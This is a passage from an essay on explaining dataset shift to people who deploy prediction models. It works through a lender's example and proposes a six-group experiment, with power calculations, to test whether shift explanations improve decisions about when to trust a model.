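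An explanation can also help the lender find what to fix, which is hard with labels alone. In the earlier example, the model would be correct for 83% of the new applicants if short histories had really become more common, and for 78% if the software had misread 400 files. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the lender couldn't tell the two cases apart. But if it knows that short histories account for the change, it can check the original files of five applicants recorded as having one. If two-thirds of those records are wrong, the chance that all five are correct is 0.4%, so the lender would almost certainly find the fault that day, months before the first repayment results.

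### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether dataset explanations improve decisions, researchers would need pairs of datasets with complete labels that they could hide from participants. Each participant would see a model, its accuracy on the old data and some information about the new data, and then decide whether to use the model on everyone, only on a named group or not at all. Before the experiment, the researchers would calculate the best choice from the labels and from how well people do the task without a model.

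The pairs should include harmless shifts, changes in the mix of records, faults in the data and pure concept shifts. The concept shifts would test whether people accept a failing model when told that the inputs don't differ. The model should work on about half the pairs, so that people can't do well by always accepting it or always refusing it.

Six randomly chosen groups of participants would be enough to separate the main effects.

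| Shown in addition to the model's old accuracy | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Measures how people decide unaided |
| An alert that the data have changed | Measures the effect of a bare warning |
| The alert and an explanation of the shift | Tests the explanation |
| The alert and an accurate but irrelevant explanation of equal length | Measures the effect of seeing more information |
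| Results for 100 labelled new records | Tests the main alternative |
| The labelled results and the explanation | Shows what the explanation adds to labels |

The main result would be the gap in acceptance between where the model works and where it fails. A real explanation should produce a wider gap than an irrelevant one. If both only raised acceptance by the same amount, the real explanation would be increasing trust without improving judgment. The study should also ask participants which records they would label next and what they would repair, because an explanation may help with those choices even if it doesn't affect the first decision. Paying participants a bonus for good decisions would be better than asking them about trust.

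The experiment would need more people than the trust-junk study, which had 27 or 28 in each group. Suppose an explanation raises the share of good decisions from 60% to 70%. Detecting this improvement 80% of the time would take about 350 independent decisions in each group. If every participant makes eight decisions, and each person's decisions have a correlation of 0.1 because some people are better at the task, it would take about 75 people per group, or 450 in total. It would be hard to recruit that many loan officers or radiologists. Crowdworkers are easy to recruit, but the studies above give little reason to assume that experts would respond like the public.

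It would be better for the researchers to draw the dataset pairs at random from a large collection than to show everyone the same eight, because the result might depend on some peculiarity of those eight. The WhyShift collection would be a reasonable start, but accuracy drops in all of its reported pairs, so the researchers would have to add pairs in which the data changed and the model still performed well.
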